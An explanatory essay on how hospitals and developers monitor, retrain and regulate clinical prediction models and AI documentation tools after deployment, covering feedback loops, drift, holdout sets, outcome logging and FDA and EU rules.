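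The second proof concerns a model that was well calibrated on the old records and that doctors then used to decide whom to treat. The model can stay well calibrated only if, for each kind of patient, either the treatment didn't change or it doesn't affect the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after release is useless for treatment decisions. The warning tool is consistent with this conclusion, since patients with a 50% predicted risk got worse only 25% of the time once staff acted on its predictions.

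That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the proof covers only the outcome that the model predicts. A model that led doctors to stop a useless treatment would leave survival unchanged but spare patients the side effects. Outside the simple setting, good calibration can also be a coincidence. If sicker patients began to arrive, half of the flagged patients might again get worse, and the tool would look well calibrated and useless even though it was still preventing harm.

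### What a model learns from patients it has helped

Developers usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent records. Suppose that in the old records, 3% of patients on warfarin who took naproxen had a serious bleed, compared with 2% of similar patients who took paracetamol. A model trained on these records flags new orders for naproxen, and every doctor who sees a flag switches the patient to paracetamol. A year later, the developer retrains the model. The inputs still include the naproxen orders, because the software saved them when the flags appeared, but only 2% of these patients bled. The new model therefore predicts the same risk for naproxen as for paracetamol and stops flagging it. Doctors start prescribing naproxen again, and the bleeding rate returns to 3%.

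Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this naive updating and compare it to vaccination against flu, which can make flu so rare that the vaccine seems unnecessary. They proved that under repeated naive updating the scores may settle at a point where they predict their own effect, or may end up swinging between two values. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose 83% of such patients get treatment when their score is 50%, and that this share falls in proportion to the score:

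| Version of the model | Score | Share treated | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| 3 | 39% | 65% | 24% |
| 4 | 24% | 40% | 34% |

Each version's score is the risk observed while doctors used the previous version. The scores eventually settle at 30%, where the model is perfectly calibrated and half the patients go untreated. If doctors instead treated only patients with scores above 20%, the score would alternate between 50% and 10% indefinitely, and every version would be wrong as soon as doctors used it.

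When the response to the score is this regular, a developer can work backwards to the untreated risk. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a general theory of retraining, not a clinical one, in which

next score = untreated risk + β × current score

and β measures how strongly the score affects the outcome. In the table, the score first falls by 33 points and then rises by 22, so β is 22/(−33), or −2/3. The untreated risk is then 17% + 2/3 × 50%, which is 50%. This needs only three versions of the score, but Hardt shows that the calculation breaks down if the patients or the response to the score also change between versions. In a hospital they usually do.

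### Ordinary drift, and outcomes that arrive late

Drift also has causes unrelated to the model, such as aging populations and changing definitions. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes how a new international definition of sepsis in 2016 made models trained on the old one perform erratically.

Retraining is a reasonable response to this kind of drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted, then ran it on visits from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 when retrained every six months and 0.892 when retrained every three. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average gap between predicted and actual admission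 rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without retraining. Both studies were simulations, so the new data were safe to learn from because no doctor had acted on the predictions. Retraining on the same schedule could do damage in a hospital where staff used the predictions to keep people from needing a bed.

To detect drift, a deployer can test whether accuracy is worse than before release, or whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes both tests. Both require the true outcomes, and both could raise an alarm when the warning tool works, because preventing an outcome the tool predicted makes the prediction look wrong.

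A running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart, makes small changes easier to spot. If a model predicts 10 bad outcomes a month, the deployer might add up each month's excess over 11, never letting the total go below zero, and investigate once it passes 5. Monthly counts of 13, 12 and 14 give totals of 2, 3 and 6, so the deployer would investigate in the third month even though no single count is remarkable. Ansari and colleagues discuss a version adapted to models that change the outcomes they predict. In simulations, it became less effective the more clinicians trusted the model. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated six monitoring procedures and also found that the choice of procedure matters.

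When outcomes arrive late, the deployer can at least monitor the model's inputs and outputs, which are available immediately. A jump in patients' average age, a laboratory value that stops appearing or a doubling of the share of patients flagged would each be a reason to investigate. This monitoring would have caught the change in image format that broke the Toronto kidney model. It can't detect a change in the risk faced by patients with the same inputs, such as when a new treatment makes a disease less deadly.

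Incomplete outcome data can also mislead. If the outcome is survival to 90 days, a hospital learns of a death when it happens but can't confirm a survival until day 90, so an analysis of the known outcomes on day 30 would include only deaths. Analysts can avoid this by comparing patients after equal lengths of follow-up, for example by counting deaths within 30 days, though this misses later deaths.

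### Recording what the tool displayed and what doctors did

A log can record each score, whether and when a doctor saw it, what the doctor then did and how the patient fared. Keeping one takes staff time and raises privacy questions, but no patient has to go without the tool. Penda's software in Nairobi recorded which alerts officers saw and which it hid. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) write that most British healthcare settings lack the systems to record what doctors do after seeing a score. It is also often unclear which actions to record, since a surgeon who decides to operate may not know how much the risk score influenced her.

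With a good log, a developer could retrain the model mostly on outcomes it didn't influence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have affected. It also suggests identifying patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. But doctors probably treated those patients because they saw some reason for hope, so the patients' outcomes are again confounded by indication.

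### Keeping a group of patients without the tool

A randomised holdout avoids that problem. The deployer hides the tool's output from the doctors of some randomly chosen patients. If the tool still runs silently on this group, the deployer can tell whether a fall in precision comes from the tool's success or from drift. Suppose measured precision has fallen from 50% to 25% among patients whose doctors see the flags. If it is still 50% in the holdout, the tool is preventing harm. If it is 25% there too, the patients or their ordinary care have changed. The holdout also supplies retraining data that the tool hasn't influenced and, if it is large enough, a measure of the tool's effect on patients.

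A larger holdout gives a more accurate update but leaves more people without the tool. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated the best size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, the best holdout was 10,271 of 400,000 pregnancies, or about 2.6%. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the women held out, out of about 8,200 in the whole population. The calculation is an illustration that used synthetic data because they had no access to the original patient data, and no hospital has put it into practice.

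They argue that going without a holdout can be unethical, because the errors then affect everybody. Under their assumptions, the total cost of the holdout strategy grows only with the two-thirds power of the number of patients, so a population 1,000 times as large would have about 100 times the total cost. If the score instead stayed slightly wrong for everyone, the same increase in population would multiply the total cost by 1,000.

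The women in the holdout may disagree, and Chislett and colleagues take their view more seriously. Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other people, and a model retrained on them would be less accurate for everyone else. Holding out whole hospitals or districts gives neighbours the same care, but makes care depend on where people live. Randomised trials usually require real doubt about which treatment is better. There is no such doubt once a score has been shown to help, and it is unclear why anyone would be using a score that hasn't.

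Their answer depends on the tool. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency admission over the next year, and it is only one of many things family doctors can consider. Withholding the score for some patients would do little immediate harm, so they think a holdout might be defensible. They reject a holdout for Epic's sepsis model, with or without consent, because a missed warning could kill someone within hours. This objection assumes that the alerts help. When hundreds of hospitals installed the first version, there was little independent evidence that it was even accurate, and a holdout at that point would have deprived patients of very little.

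### Switching the tool on at different times

A health system can also give every site the tool in stages, randomising the order. In this stepped-wedge design, four hospitals might start in January, four in April and four in July. Until July, researchers can compare hospitals that have the tool with those still waiting, and they can also compare each hospital with its own past. The analysis has to adjust for calendar time, because more hospitals have the tool in summer than in winter, when more people are ill. Chislett and colleagues cite an example from Wales, where researchers used this design to test the effect of a primary care model that predicts emergency admissions.

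The design needs several sites that adopt the tool in random order, reliable start dates, and the same outcome data from every site. Its ethical drawback is that some hospitals get the tool later, though this delay is often unavoidable anyway. The comparison ends once the last hospital has switched on the tool. After that, the design does not help explain drift unless the developer also staggers the release of each new version. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether using a model is safe.

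### Correcting the figures afterwards

If nobody can go without the tool, analysts can try to calculate how accurate it would have looked had nobody acted on it. Ansari and colleagues derive the correction for precision:

true precision = measured precision − (effect of the tool on the rate of bad outcomes) / (share of patients flagged)

Multiplying the average effect of treatment on treated patients by the share of patients treated gives the effect of treatment on the overall rate. The tool's effect is this product after release minus the same product before release. In the warning example, staff treat 20% of all patients because of the flags and would otherwise have treated none. Treatment lowers these patients' risk by an average of 25 percentage points, so the tool changes the overall rate by −0.25 × 0.20, or −0.05. Adding 0.05/0.20 to the observed precision of 0.25 gives the correct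 50%. In simulations, corrected figures closely tracked the true ones.

The method doesn't require withholding the tool from any patient, but the analyst must know how well the treatment works, either from a trial or from records that contain every important confounder. Any error in that estimate carries over to the corrected precision, which would be 60% if the analyst thought that treatment lowered risk by 35 points. The method also assumes a yes-or-no outcome, a tool that influences doctors only through its flags, and one prediction per patient, which rules out a score that the software recalculates every 15 minutes. So far, the method has been used in simulations, with no reported use in a working hospital.

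Ansari and colleagues point out that simply adding the treatment to the model's inputs can widen the gap between its predictions and the observed outcomes. Treated patients are usually sicker, so the model may learn that treatment raises risk.

### Testing for performativity with random predictions

These remedies matter only if a prediction affects its outcome, which a developer may want to check before release. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random. Half of the cases get a prediction of "yes" and half "no", regardless of the facts. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the predictions must have caused the difference. Comparing cases by their real predictions wouldn't show this, because a decent model gives "yes" and "no" to different kinds of people.

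If the outcome occurs in a share α₀ of one group and α₁ of the other, the number of cases needed in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

For rates of 50% and 25%, the required sample size is only 29. For 2.0% and 1.5%, it is about 5,300, roughly half the 10,800 that an ordinary trial needs to detect the same difference. This saving is illusory because an average result at this sample size only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time.

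Gower-Winter and Krempl added artificial effects to several datasets, including medical ones, and then tried the test on real data from a Japanese fashion website. The site placed recommended clothes at random positions on the page. They treated these positions as the predictions and customers' clicks as the outcomes. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it only 52% of the time, even with samples of 100,000. The test can also miss an effect that raises risk for some people and lowers it for others, because the two may cancel out.

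In medicine, such a test could be far harder to justify ethically than a holdout, which withholds information from doctors but doesn't give them false information. Few ethics committees would let a researcher tell doctors that randomly chosen patients are unlikely to survive. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that these tests may be unethical in some settings, and suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model there at all if no other method can detect a subtle effect. They leave late outcomes to future work, so a developer would have to wait for every result or test on an incomplete set.

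## How findings get back to developers

However a hospital discovers a problem with a tool, nothing improves until the finding reaches someone who can change it. The woman on warfarin who took naproxen had her bleed in another town, and the developer of the prescribing flag never heard about it. Five things would have to happen before her case could lead to a better flag:

| Step | Who holds the information | How it can fail |
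|---|---|---|
| Someone records the bleed | The emergency department | The notes don't mention naproxen |
| Someone links it to the flag | The emergency department has the bleed, and the family practice has the log | The two systems don't share records |
| Someone judges whether the dismissed flag mattered | A reviewer with both records | Nobody has both |
| Someone tells a person who can act | The practice | Reporting it is nobody's job |
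| Someone changes the tool | The developer | One case is weak evidence |

If seven in ten bleeds got through each step, only about 17 in 100 would lead to a change. Those cases would also be unrepresentative, because staff are more likely to report the worst or strangest bleeds.

It is hard to judge whether the drug combination caused a particular bleed. Suppose, as before, that 3% of patients who take both drugs have a serious bleed, compared with 2% of similar patients who take paracetamol. Two of every three bleeds among patients taking both drugs would then have happened anyway, and no reviewer can tell which. To learn whether dismissed flags matter, the developer needs bleeding rates, which require data on patients who did not bleed, and nobody files reports about those patients.

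A single report is more useful when the case itself shows the fault, such as a flag on the wrong patient's record. ECRI, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, has expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that the nonprofit also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. He didn't give a timetable or name any participating hospitals. He urged hospitals to decide, before they start using a device, how they will detect failures and who can take it offline.

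### Records the developer may not see

In the United States, a company that handles identifiable records for a hospital may generally use them only as its contract with the hospital allows. A contract written to keep a tool running may not let the company train the tool's next version on those records, let alone follow patients to another hospital. Removing identifying details solves some of these problems but can also destroy the link between a decision and its result. One standard method, Safe Harbor, removes names and exact dates, so a developer can't match a prescription in May with a bleed in July.

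The developer doesn't always need patient records. If the family practice and the emergency department had permission to match their patients, they could send the developer only four totals: how many patients bled and how many didn't when doctors followed the flag, and the same two counts when doctors dismissed it. Confounding would still be a problem, because doctors dismiss some flags for good reasons.

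The Canadian imaging platform PACS-AI also keeps all data in the hospitals' own archives. Kadoury and colleagues explain that the same packaged model can run on several of these archives. A privacy assessment under Québec's health information law, which they consider more prescriptive than American or European privacy law, found no structural barrier to using the platform, but it led to new practices at each site, such as mentioning AI in the imaging consent form and logging who looked at what. Privacy law therefore needn't prevent feedback, at least when developers can work inside a hospital's own systems.

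Google's framework from November 2026 leaves the monitoring of health outcomes to the long term, partly because of data silos. For now, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues have developers watch for drift and unstable software, while the organisations that adopt a tool watch whether people are using it safely. This division makes sense given what each side can see, but it makes neither side responsible for monitoring patient outcomes. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also want the findings to shape how developers train and evaluate the next model, and they call working out the rules for this "the next frontier in algorithmic governance".

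A consumer chatbot has no clinic to do the second half of this work. The company has the whole conversation but doesn't learn what happens after the user closes the app. If the chatbot tells someone to rest at home, the log is the same whether they recover, go to hospital or die. The company could send a follow-up question a week later, but the users who fared worst would be among the least likely to answer. In Google's SymptomAI study, fewer than one user in ten reported a diagnosis from a clinician, though many of the others may never have seen a clinician.

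### What can be changed, and how fast

One company may train a base model, a second may build a medical product on it, and a clinic may then use the product. Each of them can change different things:

| What changes | Who can change it | A finding that would call for it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The clinic or the product's developer | Too many false alarms | Hours to days |
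| Prompt (the written instructions the software sends to a language model) | The product's developer | The same mistake keeps appearing | Days to weeks |
| Interface | The product's developer | Doctors see the advice too late | Weeks to months |
| Staff training | The clinic | Doctors dismiss good advice | Weeks to months |
| Model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Whoever trained the model | Risk estimates are wrong for some patients | Months |

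Testing a change can take longer than making it, and the quickest change is often the wrong one. For example, if a model's flag appears after the patient has left, raising the threshold will reduce the number of flags, but the remaining ones will still come too late to be useful. Penda's clinics in Nairobi made more progress by showing AI Consult's advice earlier and coaching their staff.

Complaints need some structure to reach the right person. When clinicians rate an output badly in PACS-AI, the software prompts them to choose a reason. Of 140 bad ratings at the Montreal Heart Institute, 41 were for a missed finding, 33 for a disputed measurement, 24 for unclear or wordy text, 19 for the wrong images or the wrong side of the body, and 14 for a slow result. A missed finding may require retraining, while a slow result may only require a faster computer. If a clinician redraws a model's outline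 on a scan, the platform saves the correction with the model's version number so that developers can train on it later.

Kadoury and colleagues found no publicly documented commercial platform with an open, hospital-controlled system for retraining models on patient outcomes. They haven't reported patient outcomes from their own platform.

### An agent that writes in the patient's record

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback process that led to changes. The agent, Hyperscribe, listens to a visit and drafts entries for the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Canvas Medical makes both Hyperscribe and the record system it works in, which removes one of the usual obstacles to getting findings back to developers. The company also employs several of the study's authors.

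Clinicians typed comments during or after visits, and staff investigated each one. Some investigations led to a fix, and others to an explanation that the software was working as intended. Before releasing a changed version, the team tested it on 823 stored cases, using rubrics that 20 clinicians had written for those cases.

The study covers 107 comments from September to December 2025, some of which raised several points. Of these, 42 were about missing or inadequate entries, often treatment plans that were too short, 22 were about the controls, 18 were about the level of detail, and 26 contained praise. Eight were about Hyperscribe confusing the speakers. When one patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems, the draft recorded them as hers. The team rewrote the prompt to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a speech recognition service better at telling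 voices apart. Such complaints then fell to two. The team also redesigned the recording buttons and let clinicians specify how their notes should look.

The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, while the share with praise rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the process works. The change is encouraging, but these percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. They also aren't error rates, and they may have improved because clinicians stopped reporting faults they had already reported, or because the least satisfied stopped using the software. A count of comments also gives a confusing button the same weight as a dangerous mistake. One of the study's examples of a problem that needed longer investigation is "cross-patient data contamination", whose cause was still unclear.

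The tests on stored cases produced a different picture:

| Version of Hyperscribe | Median rubric score |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% |
| New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% |
| Stricter output format | 83.6% |
| Looking for instructions section by section | 83.3% |
| Newer base models | 94.7% |
| Smaller models for the simpler steps | 94.8% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% |

The team's changes to prompts and structure hardly affected the median, and the 11-point rise came when newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic replaced the older ones. Shah and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The team's changes may still have helped. Stored transcripts can't show whether a stop button has improved, and a median barely moves when a change helps only the few patients who talked about their fathers.

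Once the clinicians had spent 919 hours on the rubrics, testing each version cost about $3,600, so a developer can afford to test often. But the clinicians said treatment plans were among the hardest things to write criteria for, and these plans are the part of the record most likely to affect a patient's health.

### Learning from what doctors delete

Knowtex, another company whose software drafts notes, gets feedback without asking doctors for any extra work. Two of its employees, Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose a measure called effort reduction:

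effort reduction = draft content the doctor keeps / all draft content

The reported effort reduction across more than a million signed notes in 13 specialties was 97.99%, ranging from 96.8% in primary care and psychology to 98.9% in nephrology. Doctors' corrections also go back to Knowtex as training data, so the company trains its models on the same signal it uses to test them.

Every signed note provides this signal within hours or days, and it comes from a doctor who has met the patient, unlike most rubrics. It is also a reasonable place to start if the aim is to save doctors time. Kang and Zhang cite a randomised study they helped to write, which found that Knowtex's software increased productivity in cancer clinics.

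However, a draft that gets few edits can still be wrong. In a 500-word draft, a score of 97.99% means that the doctor deleted or rewrote about ten words. Those edits could all be matters of style, or one could correct a wrong dose. The measure also ignores anything the doctor adds. If the draft doesn't mention that the woman on warfarin takes naproxen, the score is 100% whether the doctor notices and adds it or misses it and signs the draft unchanged.

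Kang and Zhang acknowledge much of this. They write that effort reduction (ER) "is not correctness", and say that the company separately audits the accuracy of signed notes but keeps the results internal. Their protocol calls for three measures that they have withheld: completeness, the share of drafts that doctors sign, and how much scores vary between visits. They point out that without these measures, readers can't tell whether doctors kept useful medical content or standard phrases they never meant to change. Some of the text also comes from the patient's earlier notes, which doctors don't always reread.

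Even the saving in effort is uncertain, because a doctor who makes no edits may have carefully checked the draft and found it perfect, or may have signed it without reading. Kang and Zhang suggest measuring review time to distinguish the two cases, but they report no times.

Training on doctors' edits can teach a model the mistakes that doctors miss. If 100 drafts contain the same wrong dose and doctors correct 30 of them, the dose will appear wrong in 30 training examples and right in the other 70. As with any proxy, heavier optimisation could make this worse by favouring text that doctors don't bother to change.

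Kang and Zhang would also apply the measure to decision support, where it becomes the share of recommendations that doctors act on. The developer of the warfarin flag could raise this share by removing the flags that doctors tend to dismiss, including the correct ones. To find out whether patients benefit, a company would have to link at least a sample of its drafts or flags to what happened to the patients afterwards. It could start with cases where a mistake would soon become obvious, such as new prescriptions for people on warfarin.

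### Trials that finish after the model is replaced

Edits reach a developer within days, while trial results can arrive after the model is out of date. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult finished enrolling patients in July 2025, but its results came out in 2026, after newer models had overtaken GPT-4o. At least five months passed between the last follow-up and publication, longer than the period in which patients took part. Faster analysis and reporting could therefore have removed much of the delay without weakening the evidence.

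A developer also doesn't have to discard a trial's findings whenever it replaces a model. For a narrow tool like the warfarin flag, the benefit is roughly

bleeds prevented = dangerous orders × share flagged × share of flags followed × bleeds prevented per switch

Suppose doctors write 1,000 dangerous orders and each switch to paracetamol prevents 0.01 bleeds on average. A new model catches more of the orders, but it may also raise more false alarms:

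| | Old model | New model, same response | New model, less trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Share of flags followed | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Bleeds prevented | 4.0 | 4.75 | 3.8 |

In the last column, the more accurate model prevents fewer bleeds. The developer could have spent a day measuring the share flagged on stored records, and a silent trial would have revealed the extra false alarms. Finding out how doctors respond would take a few weeks of live use. Measuring how many bleeds each switch prevents requires by far the largest study, but the result depends on the drugs and the patients, not on the model, so it carries over from one version to the next. This assumes doctors still follow flags for much the same kinds of patients.

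Fewer findings carry over when a tool like AI Consult changes models, because the new model may give different advice, and following it may do more or less good. The trial's safety review covered only the advice that GPT-4o gave with Penda's prompt, so any replacement needs a review of its own. Penda also learned how often treatment fails at its clinics, how many patients answer the phone, and how much coaching officers need before they act on alerts. These findings should stay useful for longer and would help in planning the next trial.

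A clinic's model can also change without the clinic knowing. If a product relies on a base model that another company updates, the same notes may produce different advice from one month to the next. Product developers can often keep using a fixed version, but only until the other company retires it.

### What regulators require

American and European rules for AI devices mostly concern safety and performance. For most devices, they don't require the developer to show that patients do better with the tool than without it, either at first release or after an update.

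The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers in the United States can get permission for future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers changes that still need a new application. A sepsis model's developer might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of records. This would let the developer respond to findings more quickly, but the test could consist entirely of stored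 data.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asks which methods have worked best for "incorporating clinical outcomes and user feedback into model updates". The FDA accepted comments until December 2025, and the document imposes no requirements.

The agency's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is also non-binding. It raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the suggested monitoring includes repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for falling performance. None of these would measure patients' health, so if a device is released while its benefit is in doubt, repeating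 the same benchmark every year won't show whether it helps patients.

The exchange may not happen. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. It also raises the questions of how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's base model and who should do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Developers do know the most about their models, but hospitals know what happened to the patients, so making developers responsible would achieve little unless hospitals also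 share that information.

American manufacturers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. These reports include only the patient outcomes that somebody has connected with the device. Some software also falls outside the rules. A tool whose reasoning doctors can check for themselves, such as the warfarin flag, may not count as a medical device.

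The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires more of manufacturers, who must collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use, and update their assessment of its benefits and risks. They must also gather clinical data from its use, a process called post-market clinical follow-up, or justify not doing so. But the law defines clinical data as information about safety or performance, so a study of how accurately a model reads scans can count.

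The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes further monitoring duties for developers of high-risk AI, though these do not yet apply to medical devices. Deployers would have to monitor the system, pass relevant information to the developer and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate most bleeds in the weeks after a prescription, but a clinic that kept its logs only that long would have deleted them years before any kidney damage appeared. Neither law gives the developer a right to see what another hospital later recorded about the patient.
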